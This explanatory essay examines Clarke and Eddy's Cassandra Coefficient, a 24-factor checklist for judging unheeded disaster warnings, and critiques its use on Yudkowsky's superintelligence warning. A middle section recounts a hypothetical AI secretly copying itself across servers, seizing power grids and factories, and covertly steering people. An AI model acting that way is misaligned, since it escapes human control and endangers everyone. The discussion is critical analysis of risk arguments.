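# The Cassandra Coefficient and the Warning about Superintelligent AI

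## How Clarke and Eddy built the coefficient from past disasters

The Cassandra Coefficient is a checklist of 24 factors for judging whether an unheeded warning of disaster deserves a closer hearing. In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy drew the factors from seven disasters that experts had foreseen. They then applied the checklist to seven warnings of the time, about gene editing, sea level rise, pandemics, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with an internet connection) and artificial intelligence. The AI chapter covers Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Yudkowsky thinks it could arrive through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

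Richard A. Clarke coordinated counter-terrorism in the White House. R.P. Eddy served on the National Security Council and later headed Ergo, a business intelligence firm. Both had worked on several of the disasters in their book and had noticed that investigators tended to find, after a disaster, an expert who had predicted it. They wanted to know whether anyone could find such experts beforehand.

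Clarke does not count himself as a Cassandra in the book, although Hidden Brain's *The Cassandra Curse* replays the apology he made after the attacks of September 11, 2001: "Your government failed you." By 1999, and certainly by 2001, he writes, the FBI agent John P. O'Neill, the CIA director George Tenet and most of the leaders of the CIA's Counter-Terrorism Center were warning about al Qaeda too. They had what the military calls strategic warning, knowledge of the enemy's intent, but not tactical warning, knowledge of when, where and how it would attack. Clarke alleges that they lacked tactical warning because senior CIA officials kept the FBI and the White House from learning that the hijackers were already in the country, and he grants that the subject is controversial. Most leaders of the new Bush administration had been out of government for eight years. Clarke writes that they heard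 the warnings without quite believing them, because no stateless group had ever attacked the United States from within on that scale.

### The seven cases

In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the power to foresee disaster, then cursed her so that nobody would believe her. Clarke and Eddy use "Cassandra" for an expert who accurately predicts a disaster but whose warning decision-makers fail to act on, and "Cassandra Event" for the disaster itself. Clarke told Big Think, an online video series, that Cassandras have international standing in their field, have typically never predicted a disaster before, and usually run the programme that collects the data.

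The past cases begin with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which a CIA national intelligence officer saw coming. The others are Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the tsunami and nuclear meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, a mine disaster in West Virginia, the rise of ISIS, Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays earlier investors out of later investors' money) and the financial crash of 2008. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who noticed that Citigroup was paying out more to its investors than it earned, gave the warning in the 2008 case. Clarke and Eddy wanted to learn how each warner knew, why others dismissed them, and what might have got them a hearing. They say they did not attempt a definitive history. They also picked only cases in which the disaster came, which limits what readers can conclude from them.

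Hurricane Katrina shows how the factors emerged. Ivor van Heerden, a South African with a doctorate from Louisiana State University, had studied marine sciences, wetlands and coastal management. According to Clarke's article *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Penn Gazette, van Heerden became deputy director of the university's Hurricane Center in 1998 and began modelling storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane drives ashore, for greater New Orleans. He concluded that the city's levees were far too weak for a storm as powerful as Katrina turned out to be. Federal emergency agencies did not listen to the Hurricane Center's warnings, according to The Washington Times's review of the book (2017). After Katrina struck in August 2005, officials were slow to concede that van Heerden had been right, though the public had little doubt.

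Several of the 24 factors appear in this story. Van Heerden was warning about the field in which he had trained, which makes him a "proven technical expert", and he argued from surge models, which makes him "data driven". MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports a talk in which Clarke said that New Orleans had never flooded to that degree in the memory of the people van Heerden was trying to convince, which is "initial occurrence syndrome". The scale of the flood was also hard to picture, which is "magnitude overload". The warning had "response availability" because people could have acted on it, since engineers know how to strengthen a levee.

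Clarke and Eddy say they turned the stories into a checklist by noticing "common threads" across the cases and combining them into a method. They offer no statistics for this step. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, the investor Peter McCluskey points out the irony that a book which prizes data-driven warners relies mostly on anecdote.

The Fukushima story allows a comparison that most of the others don't. Its warner was a seismologist, the director of Japan's Active Fault and Earthquake Research Center. It seems that many people had said Japan's standard precautions didn't account for the evidence of a huge tsunami in the year 869. Most had no success, but the operators of one nuclear site believed a warner and protected the plant adequately. Since the danger was the same, whatever set the successful warner apart ought to be instructive. The only difference McCluskey found in the chapter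 was that this person sounded more confident, or maybe louder. If there was no other difference, we can learn something about persuasion from the comparison, but very little about how to recognise a true warning.

### The 24 factors

Clarke and Eddy sort the factors under four components: the warning, the decision-makers who must respond to it, the warner, and the critics who reject it. Reviewers agree on the factors' names but not on where "scientific reticence" belongs. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review for a US defence journal, places it under the warner, as the fault of a person who rushes out a warning before the data are complete. Clarke, speaking to Big Think, places it under the critics, as scientists' refusal to draw a conclusion until they have the usual kind of proof, by which time it may be too late. His example is James Hansen, the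 former NASA climate scientist, who expects the sea to rise much faster and higher than the United Nations panel does. Other experts told Clarke and Eddy that Hansen was making leaps of faith and not really following the scientific method, but none of them said his data were wrong. Hansen replied that a proper experiment would require melting Greenland repeatedly. The table follows Clarke because he co-wrote the book.

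| Component | Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Response availability | Somebody could still prevent or soften the disaster. |
| Warning | Initial occurrence syndrome | People disbelieve the warning because nothing like the event has happened before. |
| Warning | Erroneous consensus | Most experts agree with one another and are wrong. |
| Warning | Magnitude overload | The predicted harm is too big for people to take in. |
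| Warning | Outlandishness | The prediction sounds absurd, or like the plot of a film. |
| Warning | Invisible obvious | The danger is in plain view and people overlook it. |
| Decision-makers | Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody clearly has the job of acting. |
| Decision-makers | Agenda inertia | Leaders cling to the plans they came in with, and the warning has to compete with everything else on their desks. |
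| Decision-makers | Complexity mismatch | Understanding the warning takes expertise that the decision-makers lack. |
| Decision-makers | Ideological response rejection | The remedy offends the decision-makers' politics, so they reject the warning. |
| Decision-makers | Profiles in cowardice | Decision-makers see the danger and lack the nerve to act. |
| Decision-makers | Satisficing | Decision-makers take a token or partial measure that falls short of the threat. |
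| Decision-makers | Inability to discern the unusual | Decision-makers cannot tell an exceptional signal from routine noise. |
| Warner | Proven technical expert | The warner has a recognised record in the field of the warning. |
| Warner | Off-putting personality | The warner's manner irritates or alienates listeners. |
| Warner | Data driven | The warner argues from evidence and not from a hunch. |
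| Warner | Orthogonal thinker | The warner comes at the problem from an angle that colleagues do not use. |
| Warner | Questioner | The warner asks hard questions and doubts what most people believe. |
| Warner | Sense of personal responsibility | The warner feels bound to speak up. |
| Warner | High anxiety | The warner worries more than most people and looks for the fire exits. |
| Critics | Scientific reticence | Scientists withhold a conclusion until they have conventional proof. |
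| Critics | Personal or professional investment | The critics have money, careers or reputations at stake. |
| Critics | Non-expert rejection | People without the relevant expertise dismiss the warning. |
| Critics | "Now is not the time" fallacy | Critics grant that there may be a problem and say it can wait. |

Initial occurrence syndrome, which Clarke also calls "first occurrence syndrome", appears in nearly all the cases, and he likes to illustrate it with ISIS. Robert Ford, the American ambassador in Damascus, had spent decades in the Arab world. Clarke told Big Think that Ford saw a vacuum forming in Syria. Ford warned that a new terrorist organisation would fill it unless the United States gave the opposition there serious training and equipment. He said the group would spread into Iraq and hold territory bigger than many countries, with cities of more than a million people. No terrorist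 group had ever done that. Officials in Washington thought Ford was exaggerating, and specialists in Israel, Jordan, Britain and Germany did not foresee it either.

As Clarke describes the mistake, people consult their experience, find no example of the event, and feel excused from looking at the evidence. They mostly do this silently, without arguing that the event is impossible. Clarke answers that history consists of things that happened for the first time, and he lists 1066, 1492 and 1776. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a precedent as a refutation, but it gives no positive reason to believe a particular warning, because a great many false prophecies are also about things that have never happened.

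"Never happened before" covers two situations. In the first, the event has happened, but before the memory of anyone now deciding. Japan had a tsunami in 869, and David Morrison, the scientist whose warning about asteroids is among the book's current cases, says that large impacts have struck the Earth many times, though rarely with people on it. Someone warning of such an event can point to a physical record. In the second situation, the event has no precedent. Ford had no earlier terrorist state to examine, so he had to reason from causes: a vacuum, an angry Sunni population in Iraq, and an opposition short of arms. Decision-makers may be equally incredulous in both situations, but reasoning like Ford's is harder to check than a physical record.

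(The ISIS case carries a further complication. Joshua Sinai, reviewing the book for The Washington Times, doubts the authors' claim that arming the Free Syrian Army would have kept ISIS from taking over the opposition, because that army included substantial elements of the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood. Ford could have been right about the danger and wrong about the cure.)

Complexity mismatch is the gap between the expertise needed to understand a warning and the expertise the decision-makers have. Clarke and Eddy's example is Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst who told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Clarke says Markopolos went six times, with formulas, projections and charts, and the people he met were lawyers. Listeners who cannot follow an argument fall back on things that are easier to judge, such as whether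 other experts agree or whether the person is likeable. Eddy said in a podcast interview with Altucher, in *Secrets in Life*, that the commission found Markopolos obnoxious. A complexity mismatch therefore does harm partly by giving the warner's personality and the prevailing consensus more weight than they would have with an audience able to check the calculations.

McCluskey put a question mark beside complexity mismatch when he applied the list of factors to Madoff. His Bayesian Investor review argues that the regulators didn't need to understand the complicated reasons. They could have noticed that many finance professionals disbelieved Madoff and asked them for a simple way to catch him in a lie. Eddy's own account of the evidence tends to support McCluskey. Madoff claimed to be trading $60 billion worth of options, which was more than existed in the market, and comparing those two quantities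 takes no advanced mathematics. A complexity mismatch would be a warning that can't be reduced to such a simple check, so the Madoff case may not have been one.

Some of the remaining factors reinforce one another. Clarke says that an expert who is ridiculed becomes more insistent, which puts people off and makes them listen even less. The off-putting personality that is supposed to explain why an expert was ignored may therefore be partly a result of being ignored. According to MIT News, Clarke gave a corporate example of diffusion of responsibility in a talk at MIT. A data scientist at the credit bureau Equifax warned repeatedly that hackers could get in, but several people shared the duty to act, and the warning met with inertia. Ideology can lead people to resist a warning because they object to the remedy. A politician may not dispute the climate data but still oppose the taxes or regulations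 that accepting them would require.

### From 24 factors to a score

According to the Washington Times review, a user of the checklist works through the factors and then rates each of the four components as high, medium, low or absent. An article on IBM's security blog applies the same four grades to each of the 24 factors, but McCluskey, who tried the method, rated the components and says the book does the same. For the Madoff case, he rated the warning low, the decision-makers moderate, the warner high and the critics low. He expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of these ratings and thought they should not be surprised.

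Despite the word "coefficient", no formula turns the factors into a component rating. Garber reports that Clarke and Eddy expressly reject an algorithm and rely on the analyst's subjective judgement. He finds this faith in human beings a little quaint. Clarke defends it by saying that the whole approach consists of finding people who can see ahead, which no program does.

Clarke and Eddy define the result as a score suggesting how likely it is that someone is "a Cassandra whose warning is likely accurate, but is at risk of being ignored". This definition combines two claims, that the warning is likely accurate and that it may be ignored, and the components do not bear on both equally. A warner's expertise and use of data are some evidence that the warning is true. Agenda inertia in a ministry makes neglect more likely but is not evidence of the warning's truth. Clarke's remarks elsewhere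 fit this division. He told Big Think that the person giving the warning is the most important component. In The Penn Gazette, he lists ideology, existing agendas, the size of the problem and its apparent lack of precedent as the strongest determinants of whether people ignore an expert.

Readers have tended to notice only half of the definition. The Washington Times review describes the score as the likelihood that people will accept a warning, while the IBM article describes it as the likelihood that the predicted event will happen.

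Of the seven current warnings, Clarke and Eddy write that "we will not endorse the predictions of the possible contemporary Cassandras". They leave the decision to the reader and suggest that, if the method seems sound, society might do well to look first at the scenarios with the highest scores. The book is a safer guide to what a score means than Clarke's less cautious Penn Gazette article, which says of the same cases that the country is failing to act on advice from experts "who are very likely to be right".

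### What a high score should lead to

A high score is meant to start an inquiry, beginning with an open test of the claim. Clarke says that genuine Cassandras invite this test by handing their data to other experts and asking to be proved wrong. The critics' side of the checklist covers whether opponents engage with the data or dismiss the warning. In an interview that IBM quotes, Clarke puts the burden of proof on the people who receive the warning. They have to try to disprove it, through methods such as peer review, and if they fail they must "keep an eye on it".

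Clarke and Eddy propose four responses to a warning. Surveillance means watching for agreed signs that the danger is drawing nearer, hedging means preparing now in case the warner is right, mitigation means reducing the damage, and prevention means stopping the event. For New Orleans, these might have been regular surge modelling, an evacuation plan with the buses already under contract, houses raised above flood level, and new levees. Costs rise steeply from surveillance to prevention, so Clarke and Eddy want decision-makers to say openly which response they have chosen. They warn in particular against satisficing, and Garber notes that commissioning further study can be a form of it when the threat calls for more. Surveillance alone could easily become satisficing too.

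Busy officials rarely look for more problems, so Clarke and Eddy call for a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President. The Penn Gazette article describes it most fully. The office would have a broad and deliberately vague mandate to look across departments for impending disasters that no part of government is addressing, and it would leave continuing problems such as obesity to others. It would encourage agencies to tolerate dissent from qualified experts, and it would train a small group drawn from every cabinet department to recognise early warnings. Clarke's nearest existing model is the Epidemic Intelligence Service, the "disease detectives" of the US Public Health Service. Clarke and Eddy also set up the Annual Cassandra Award, a prize of up to 10,000 dollars, to attract nominations from the public.

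McCluskey thought such an office was cheap enough to be worth trying, but saw little in the book to suggest it would make much difference. Garber objected that officials already have China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to think about, on limited budgets, and that the book gives them no way to rank an asteroid or a pandemic against a hostile state.

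## How the authors applied it to superintelligence

Clarke told Big Think that he and Eddy disagreed about including artificial intelligence in *Warnings*. Clarke did not see a problem, because he thought people could always unplug a misbehaving computer. He now admits that he had not understood the danger. Eddy persuaded him by asking which people with a general concern, rather than expertise in AI, were talking about the danger. They were Bill Gates of Microsoft, Elon Musk of Tesla and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Clarke decided that if those men were worried, there might be an expert predicting a disaster. He and Eddy looked for one and found Yudkowsky.

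The authors therefore found their warner through the worries of famous non-specialists. That is a reasonable way to find a topic, but it is at odds with their checklist, where "non-expert rejection" is one of the signs of an unheeded Cassandra. If disbelief among non-experts is weak evidence about whether a warning is true, their belief should be too.

The worriers' fame also gives reason to doubt that anybody was ignoring the warning. A reviewer at Mal Warwick on Books objects that the book's Cassandras have been "anything but ignored", and Yudkowsky had supporters by the time the book came out. According to a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website, 341 donors gave $2.5 million to his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in its 2017 fundraiser. The same newsletter quotes the researcher Viktoriya Krakovna's impression that long-term AI safety was "slowly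 going mainstream" at that year's NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But Clarke and Eddy's definition depends on whether decision-makers act, and this support came from donors and researchers rather than governments. Yudkowsky still did not have the limits on AI that Clarke says he wanted.

Clarke says that he and Eddy chose the issues first and then looked for someone warning about each. In the historical cases, a disaster had already proved the warner right. No disaster had done so for anyone warning about AI, so their choice of warner mattered a good deal, and Clarke does not say who else they considered. Garber notes that the book's current warners are mostly scientists at prestigious academic institutions. Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist at an institute he founded. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of a later book of his, he set it up in 2000 to build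 a superintelligence and only later turned to preventing a dangerous one.

### The warning, step by step

Clarke and Eddy laid out Yudkowsky's argument in a 2017 essay for GeekWire, a technology news site, and Clarke repeated it in his interview. It begins with software that improves software. The AI of the time was "weak" AI, which did narrow jobs such as stacking boxes or trading stocks, but machine-learning programs could already make themselves better at reaching goals that people had set. Clarke said that Google had AI writing software for further AI, and that people there were afraid they didn't fully understand how it worked. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits the underlying idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement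 would help them find more, and their intelligence would soon far exceed ours.

Clarke says an AI might be under human control one day and far beyond human understanding the next. In the essay, he and Eddy are less definite, writing that the AI might improve gradually or within a second of someone switching it on. Yudkowsky told them that once an AI begins to look as if it might outthink people, systems far beyond human ability are "not very far away".

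Such a machine would have its own goals, and it could kill people without hating them because it could use their atoms for something else. Humanity would survive only if that happened to suit the machine. Clarke and Eddy write that it could secretly copy itself onto servers around the world, seize power grids, telephone networks and factories through the internet, build robots, and steer people's decisions without their knowledge. Clarke's original objection would no longer hold once the machine had copied itself, because there would no longer be a single computer to unplug.

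Yudkowsky argues that safeguards must be in place before an AI can broadly rewrite itself, because afterwards it will be too late to add them. No one knows how long that leaves, and he told Clarke and Eddy that it could be five years, forty or sixty. He wants to build "friendly AI", his term for an AI designed from the start with something like human ethics that will survive as it reprograms itself. According to the essay, he is pretty sure that he will fail. In his interview, though not in the essay, Clarke also proposes an international treaty to limit AI development, with monitoring to make sure that AI stays within the limits.

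Most of this argument depends on how quickly AI could improve itself. If self-improvement took decades, engineers could study and correct the early failures, and the claim that every safeguard must come beforehand would be much weaker, even if the machines' goals were as indifferent to people as Yudkowsky fears. The economist Robin Hanson argued with him about this point in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which the two later published as a book with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Clarke and Eddy give the possibility of gradual improvement half a sentence in their essay.

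### The case under the four components

In the introduction to their book, Clarke and Eddy promise to work out a coefficient for each of the people now giving warnings. In the essay, they ask whether Yudkowsky is a modern-day Cassandra but don't answer, and AI gets no rating of high, medium or low there or in Clarke's interview. Eddy has since endorsed Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book on the same danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing, "This is our warning." Even without a rating, what he and Clarke said in 2017 is relevant to many of the factors.

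Initial occurrence syndrome clearly applies to the warning itself, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence. James Miller grants in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* that this makes claims about the risk easy to dismiss as fearmongering, so he pairs thirteen ways in which superintelligence might go wrong with historical cases where a similar pattern did serious harm. Outlandishness applies too. Clarke told his interviewer that people don't take the warning seriously partly because they have already seen this plot in a Hollywood movie. He and Eddy also quote a 2011 radio interview in which the programmer Keefe Roedersheimer said that the real thing would be much worse than *The Terminator*, because everybody would be dead and there would be no human resistance. When they asked Yudkowsky what was at stake, he said "everything", and a loss of that size is an obvious candidate for magnitude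 overload. All three factors help explain why people disbelieve the warning, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

The first problem among decision-makers is that no one is in charge. Clarke and Eddy write that numerous covert efforts to create superintelligence are under way around the world, and that no supranational organisation can track them all, much less predict which will succeed. They don't call this "diffusion of responsibility", but the label fits. Garber thought the book gave too little attention to global governance and to the new norms that AI might require. Clarke himself is probably an example of complexity mismatch, since by his own account his first thought was to pull the plug, even though he had spent more than a decade in the White House.

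Satisficing is the only factor that Clarke and Eddy name outright. They write that Yudkowsky and his supporters regard "wait and see" as a form of it, and as a "Kevorkian prescription", after Jack Kevorkian, the doctor who helped patients to kill themselves. But surveillance is one of the four responses that Clarke and Eddy recommend, and it is sensible if the danger gives signs early enough for people to act on them. Yudkowsky thinks the signs will come too late or never come. He and Soares have since argued, in *Will there be warning shots?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs too weak to be dangerous may never do anything unambiguously alarming, and that a series of feeble escape attempts would soon stop being news. Someone who expects slow progress has no reason to regard waiting as satisficing, so the score on this factor depends partly on whether the warning is true.

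The essay gives the critics the least attention. Clarke and Eddy call Yudkowsky "a divisive figure" but do not say who opposes him. One critic who fits the checklist is the science journalist who interviewed him in 2008 and later wrote, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he found Yudkowsky's beliefs "preposterous", mentioning them alongside a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. That looks like non-expert rejection. One could set Hanson aside as an economist, but a rule strict enough to exclude him would probably exclude Yudkowsky too, and Hanson argued about the substance at length. None of the four critic factors describes somebody who understands the argument and thinks it is wrong.

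(A critic who says that AI safety can wait also commits the "now is not the time" fallacy. A decision-maker who takes the critic's advice is satisficing. The checklist thus counts one attitude under two components, which could raise a score without any new evidence.)

### Yudkowsky and Doudna as experts

Clarke regards the warner as the most important component. At MIT he said that a Cassandra can't be "any old person off the street" but has to be "a recognized, acknowledged expert in the field", MIT News reported. He went through the factors aloud for Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, whom he credits with inventing the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9. He called her "the expert" because she created the method, and he counted her as data driven because she has so much evidence of what it can do. He also said that her warning is about something that has never happened,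 that it sounds like Hollywood, and that it isn't clear whose job it would be to make or enforce the rules.

He does no such check for Yudkowsky in the same interview, saying instead that Yudkowsky has "dedicated his life and all of his work" to the threat. Dedication is good evidence of a sense of personal responsibility, another factor on the list, but many people have dedicated their lives to ideas that turned out to be wrong.

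How well Yudkowsky fits "proven technical expert" depends on the field. In 2017 he had no achievement in building AI systems comparable to Doudna's invention. He had a much better claim to expertise in the theory of what a superintelligence might do and how to make one safe. The *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two chapters in a 2008 Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks, a paper at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence and a 2012 chapter on friendly AI. Ben Garfinkel has questioned Yudkowsky's forecasting record, but in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* he grants two obvious reasons for taking the estimates seriously: Yudkowsky has probably thought about the topic more than anyone else, and he developed many of the initial arguments. This is real expertise, but it is in an argument, whereas van Heerden, who warned about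 Hurricane Katrina, knew about actual marshes and storm surges.

"Data driven" fits Yudkowsky less well. Big Think describes Cassandras as "always experts with strong data to support their claim", but a published abstract of Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, refers to "the lack of empirical data to quantify AI risks". There was no superintelligence to measure, so he could not offer the open test of his data that Clarke expects from a true Cassandra. He could share his reasoning, which Hanson attacked, but in 2008 neither man could run an experiment to settle how fast a self-improving machine would improve. By the standard Clarke applies to Doudna, Yudkowsky was a partial fit for technical expertise and a weak one for data.

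However, Doudna's advantage may be smaller than Clarke's emphatic answers suggest. The scenarios that he and Eddy discussed with her include North Korea or China breeding super-soldiers, and a caste society in which gene editors design some people for menial work and others to rule. Her data show what CRISPR does to a genome, but not what a government would want to do with it. McCluskey makes much the same point in his Bayesian Investor review, where he says that Doudna understands her technology more clearly than any other warner in the book understands theirs, yet the warnings "sound like Hollywood fantasy". There is little controversy about what gene editing can do, but a lot of confusion about what people want. Doudna and Yudkowsky are therefore both going beyond their data when she forecasts the behaviour of states and he forecasts the behaviour of a machine that does not exist. Doudna's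 technology does exist, though, and other laboratories can check what it does.

### Two errors in the AI chapter

In his Bayesian Investor review, McCluskey writes that he thinks the book presents Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but contains two mistakes. The first is Clarke and Eddy's claim that nearly every computer scientist and neuroscientist with expertise in the field believes the intelligence explosion will happen within seventy years, and that most predict it by 2040. McCluskey replies that less than half of the experts predict an intelligence explosion. He suspects that Clarke and Eddy confused it with human-level AI, and says that experts had more doubts even about that than the two acknowledge.

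A researcher can expect machines to match people by mid-century and also expect them to improve slowly from there, so predicted dates for human-level AI don't support the sudden jump that makes Yudkowsky's warning so urgent. Yudkowsky did not claim that they do. He told Clarke and Eddy that "nobody on the planet knows" when superintelligence will come. His case for starting early rests on that ignorance, so the correction does not weaken it.

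McCluskey's correction makes Yudkowsky look more like the Cassandra the checklist describes, but it also gives readers less reason to believe him. If nearly all the experts agreed with him about the explosion, their agreement would be evidence that he was right about it. However, "erroneous consensus" would not apply on that point, and he would be an odd Cassandra, since a Cassandra is supposed to disagree with other experts. A user who simply counted matching factors might therefore raise the score after learning that fewer experts agreed with him.

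Clarke and Eddy's second mistake is to say that Yudkowsky envisions "a system of checks and balances" to keep the growth of advanced AI auditable and controllable, a phrase they repeat in the GeekWire essay. McCluskey thinks they took the idea from politics without enough thought. He writes that in Yudkowsky's scenario it would work about as well as mice trying to control humans by setting up checks and balances among the humans. He mentions another book, *Beyond AI*, that does advocate something similar, but its argument depends on denying that an intelligence explosion would let a single AI take over the world. Yudkowsky's proposal, Friendly AI, is supposed to work by giving the machine goals that it will keep, so that nobody has to restrain it later.

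This error bears on response availability. Auditors and divided powers are familiar tools, so a reader who thinks they would work will conclude that somebody could act on the warning immediately. Without them, Yudkowsky's own programme is left with an unsolved technical problem that he doubts he will solve in time. Clarke's treaty avoids part of McCluskey's objection, because limits on development would bind human developers while humans were still in charge. But the treaty would need an organisation able to find all the projects, which Clarke and Eddy say the world lacks.

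## Whether the coefficient separates true warnings from false ones

In all seven past cases in *Warnings*, the predicted disaster happened. The book gives much less space to false alarms. On his blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey mentions two that appear briefly: the Y2K bug, a fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, and the "population bomb", a prediction that famines would increase from the 1970s. He could not tell how the book's advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes.

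Clarke wants the coefficient to do more than explain why people ignore experts. In The Penn Gazette he writes that the attributes Cassandras share "should allow us to distinguish in advance" between someone likely to be right and a Chicken Little. Testing that claim would require studying people whose warnings proved false.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the missing cases. Suppose there are 1,000 warnings of disaster and 20 are true, so the base rate (the share of all warnings that prove true) is 2%. Suppose people using the checklist give a high score to 80% of the true warnings and 30% of the false ones. They will then give high scores to 16 true warnings and 294 false ones, so only about 5% of the warnings with high scores are true.

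Clarke and Eddy's seven cases provide evidence only about the 80% figure for true warnings, and they are a generous test of it because Clarke and Eddy drew the factors from those same cases. The cases provide no evidence about the 30% figure for false warnings, which greatly affects how informative a high score is. If that figure were 5%, only 49 false warnings would score high, and about a quarter of the high-scoring warnings would be true. If it were 80%, true and false warnings would be equally likely to score high, so a high score would provide no evidence that a warning was true.

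The banking case gives some reason to worry about that number. McCluskey, who picks companies to invest in for a living, says that thousands of people about as competent as the analyst who warned about Citigroup warn that something is wrong with a particular company in order to attract attention or manipulate markets. He ignores most of them because he sees too little difference between the warnings that turn out to be right and those that turn out to be wrong. In a comment under Clarke's Penn Gazette article, a reader named Ralph Gonzalez similarly wrote that he could start a blog for every major city in the world, forecast a severe economic downturn in each, and be right about a few of them.

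Clarke has an answer to Gonzalez. His typical Cassandra has never predicted a disaster before, which rules out someone who has predicted hundreds, though this criterion is not one of the 24 factors. The criterion doesn't rule out a thousand people who each predict one disaster, a few of whom will be right by luck. Anyone who starts from the disasters and looks for people who predicted them will find those few.

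### Truth and neglect

A factor is evidence for a warning only if it is more common among true warnings than among false ones. Initial occurrence syndrome and outlandishness fail this test. An off-putting personality also fails, because cranks tend to have one too.

The 24 factors divide up roughly as follows.

| Bearing on the warning | Factors |
|---|---|
| Direct evidence that it is true | Proven technical expert; data driven |
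| Reasons to discount its critics | Non-expert rejection; personal or professional investment |
| Reasons people might neglect it, true or false | Initial occurrence syndrome; magnitude overload; outlandishness; diffusion of responsibility; agenda inertia; complexity mismatch; ideological response rejection; off-putting personality; scientific reticence |
| Traits that pioneers and cranks share | Orthogonal thinker; questioner; sense of personal responsibility; high anxiety |
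| Judgements that assume it is true | Erroneous consensus; invisible obvious; profiles in cowardice; satisficing; inability to discern the unusual; "now is not the time" fallacy |
| Whether acting would help | Response availability |

Only two factors are direct evidence that a warning is true. Discounting the critics is useful but limited. If a company pays experts to dispute a warning, as Clarke says the tobacco industry did over smoking, their disagreement is poor evidence against the warning. But the payment isn't evidence that the warning is true, because a company has just as much reason to pay experts to dispute a false claim about its products.

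The factors that assume the warning is true are a bigger problem, because nobody can call a consensus erroneous or a partial measure inadequate without first deciding that the warner is right. Someone who believes the warning will therefore tick all six, while a sceptic will tick none, and both will think the checklist supports their view.

High anxiety is a slightly different case. Clarke compares anxious, capable people to a diner who smells smoke before anyone else and pulls the fire alarm. Such people will probably detect more real dangers than the rest of us and also raise more false alarms.

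Clarke's best test of truth is to challenge other experts to prove the data wrong, but that is not on the list either. Surviving a serious attempt at refutation by someone capable is better evidence than a doctorate. However, the challenge covers only the data, and a forecast of something unprecedented is most likely to go wrong in the inference from the data to the conclusion. James Hansen's critics objected to his inference, and Yudkowsky's warning consists almost entirely of inference.

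### Other people's attempts to use it

When McCluskey applied the checklist to Madoff, he rated only one of the four components high, the warner. He concluded that the book's advice would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff "somewhat low priority". This result is awkward because Madoff is one of the seven cases from which Clarke and Eddy built the checklist. McCluskey is a single, sceptical reader, so his scoring cannot show how often other people would miss a true warning. But it suggests that nobody should take even the 80% in the example for granted.

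His notes on the individual factors are more informative than the total. He found that ten factors supported the warning, eight did not, and six were unclear. He marked high anxiety as unclear because he did not know where to find good evidence about strangers' anxiety. The ten included both factors that are direct evidence of truth. Initial occurrence syndrome, agenda inertia, diffusion of responsibility and scientific reticence, which all concern neglect, were among the eight that did not support it. For example, the warning got no mark for novelty because Ponzi schemes were not new. A well-evidenced warning was therefore given lower priority partly because the usual reasons for neglecting a warning were absent.

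McCluskey also began detailed analyses of four other warnings, about al Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s to attack the United States, the underdiagnosis of hypothyroidism, the exhaustion of IPv4 internet addresses, and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide. He stopped when he found himself repeating the same doubts and answering each with "a firm 'maybe'". The al Qaeda warning came true on September 11, 2001, and the warning about dihydrogen monoxide, which is water, is an old joke about scaremongering. McCluskey thought becoming less certain had done him good, but he was puzzled about whether Clarke and Eddy wanted that result.

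The Hill's opinion piece *UFOs, intelligence and Cassandra's curse* shows how well the framework fits when the user already believes the warning. Marik von Rennenkampff, a former State Department analyst, finds agenda inertia in Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's remark that he preferred to concentrate on known threats. He also finds initial occurrence syndrome and complexity mismatch among policymakers. All three concern neglect of a warning and could be present whether the UFOs were alien craft, foreign drones or sensor errors.

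Von Rennenkampff also offers evidence. He says private citizens have analysed three government videos in great detail, and that mathematical modelling of a 2015 encounter supports what the witnesses reported. Other experts could check that work, and its value does not depend on how busy Kendall was. But von Rennenkampff gives no scores. He finds most of the signs of a Cassandra but identifies no definite disaster, and he concedes that the phenomenon "may (or may not) pose a grave threat".

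Joe Weiss, an engineer who warns about cyberattacks on industrial control systems, related the coefficient to his own warning in an article that NettedAutomation (2017) excerpted. He complains that people want to wait "until something big happens", but he also says he has documented more than 950 actual cases, which is evidence that bears on whether his warning is true. His application of the coefficient is not independent, because he had known Clarke since 2001 and is the subject of the book's chapter on the Internet of Things.

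### How often warnings come true

The 2% base rate in the example was invented, and the true figure is hard to find. The closest thing to an estimate comes from Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, whose book is the subject of Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur examined 31 warnings about the health risks of technology that Edward Lawless had earlier identified as public controversies between 1948 and 1971. With a generation's hindsight, Mazur judged 18 valid and 13 not.

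That is a base rate of 58%. With the same invented rates of 80% and 30%, about 79% of high-scoring warnings would be true, compared with 5% before. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, since the checklist is unchanged. Mazur's figure does not apply to Cassandras, because all the warnings he studied had already become public controversies, while Cassandras' warnings are supposed to have been ignored.

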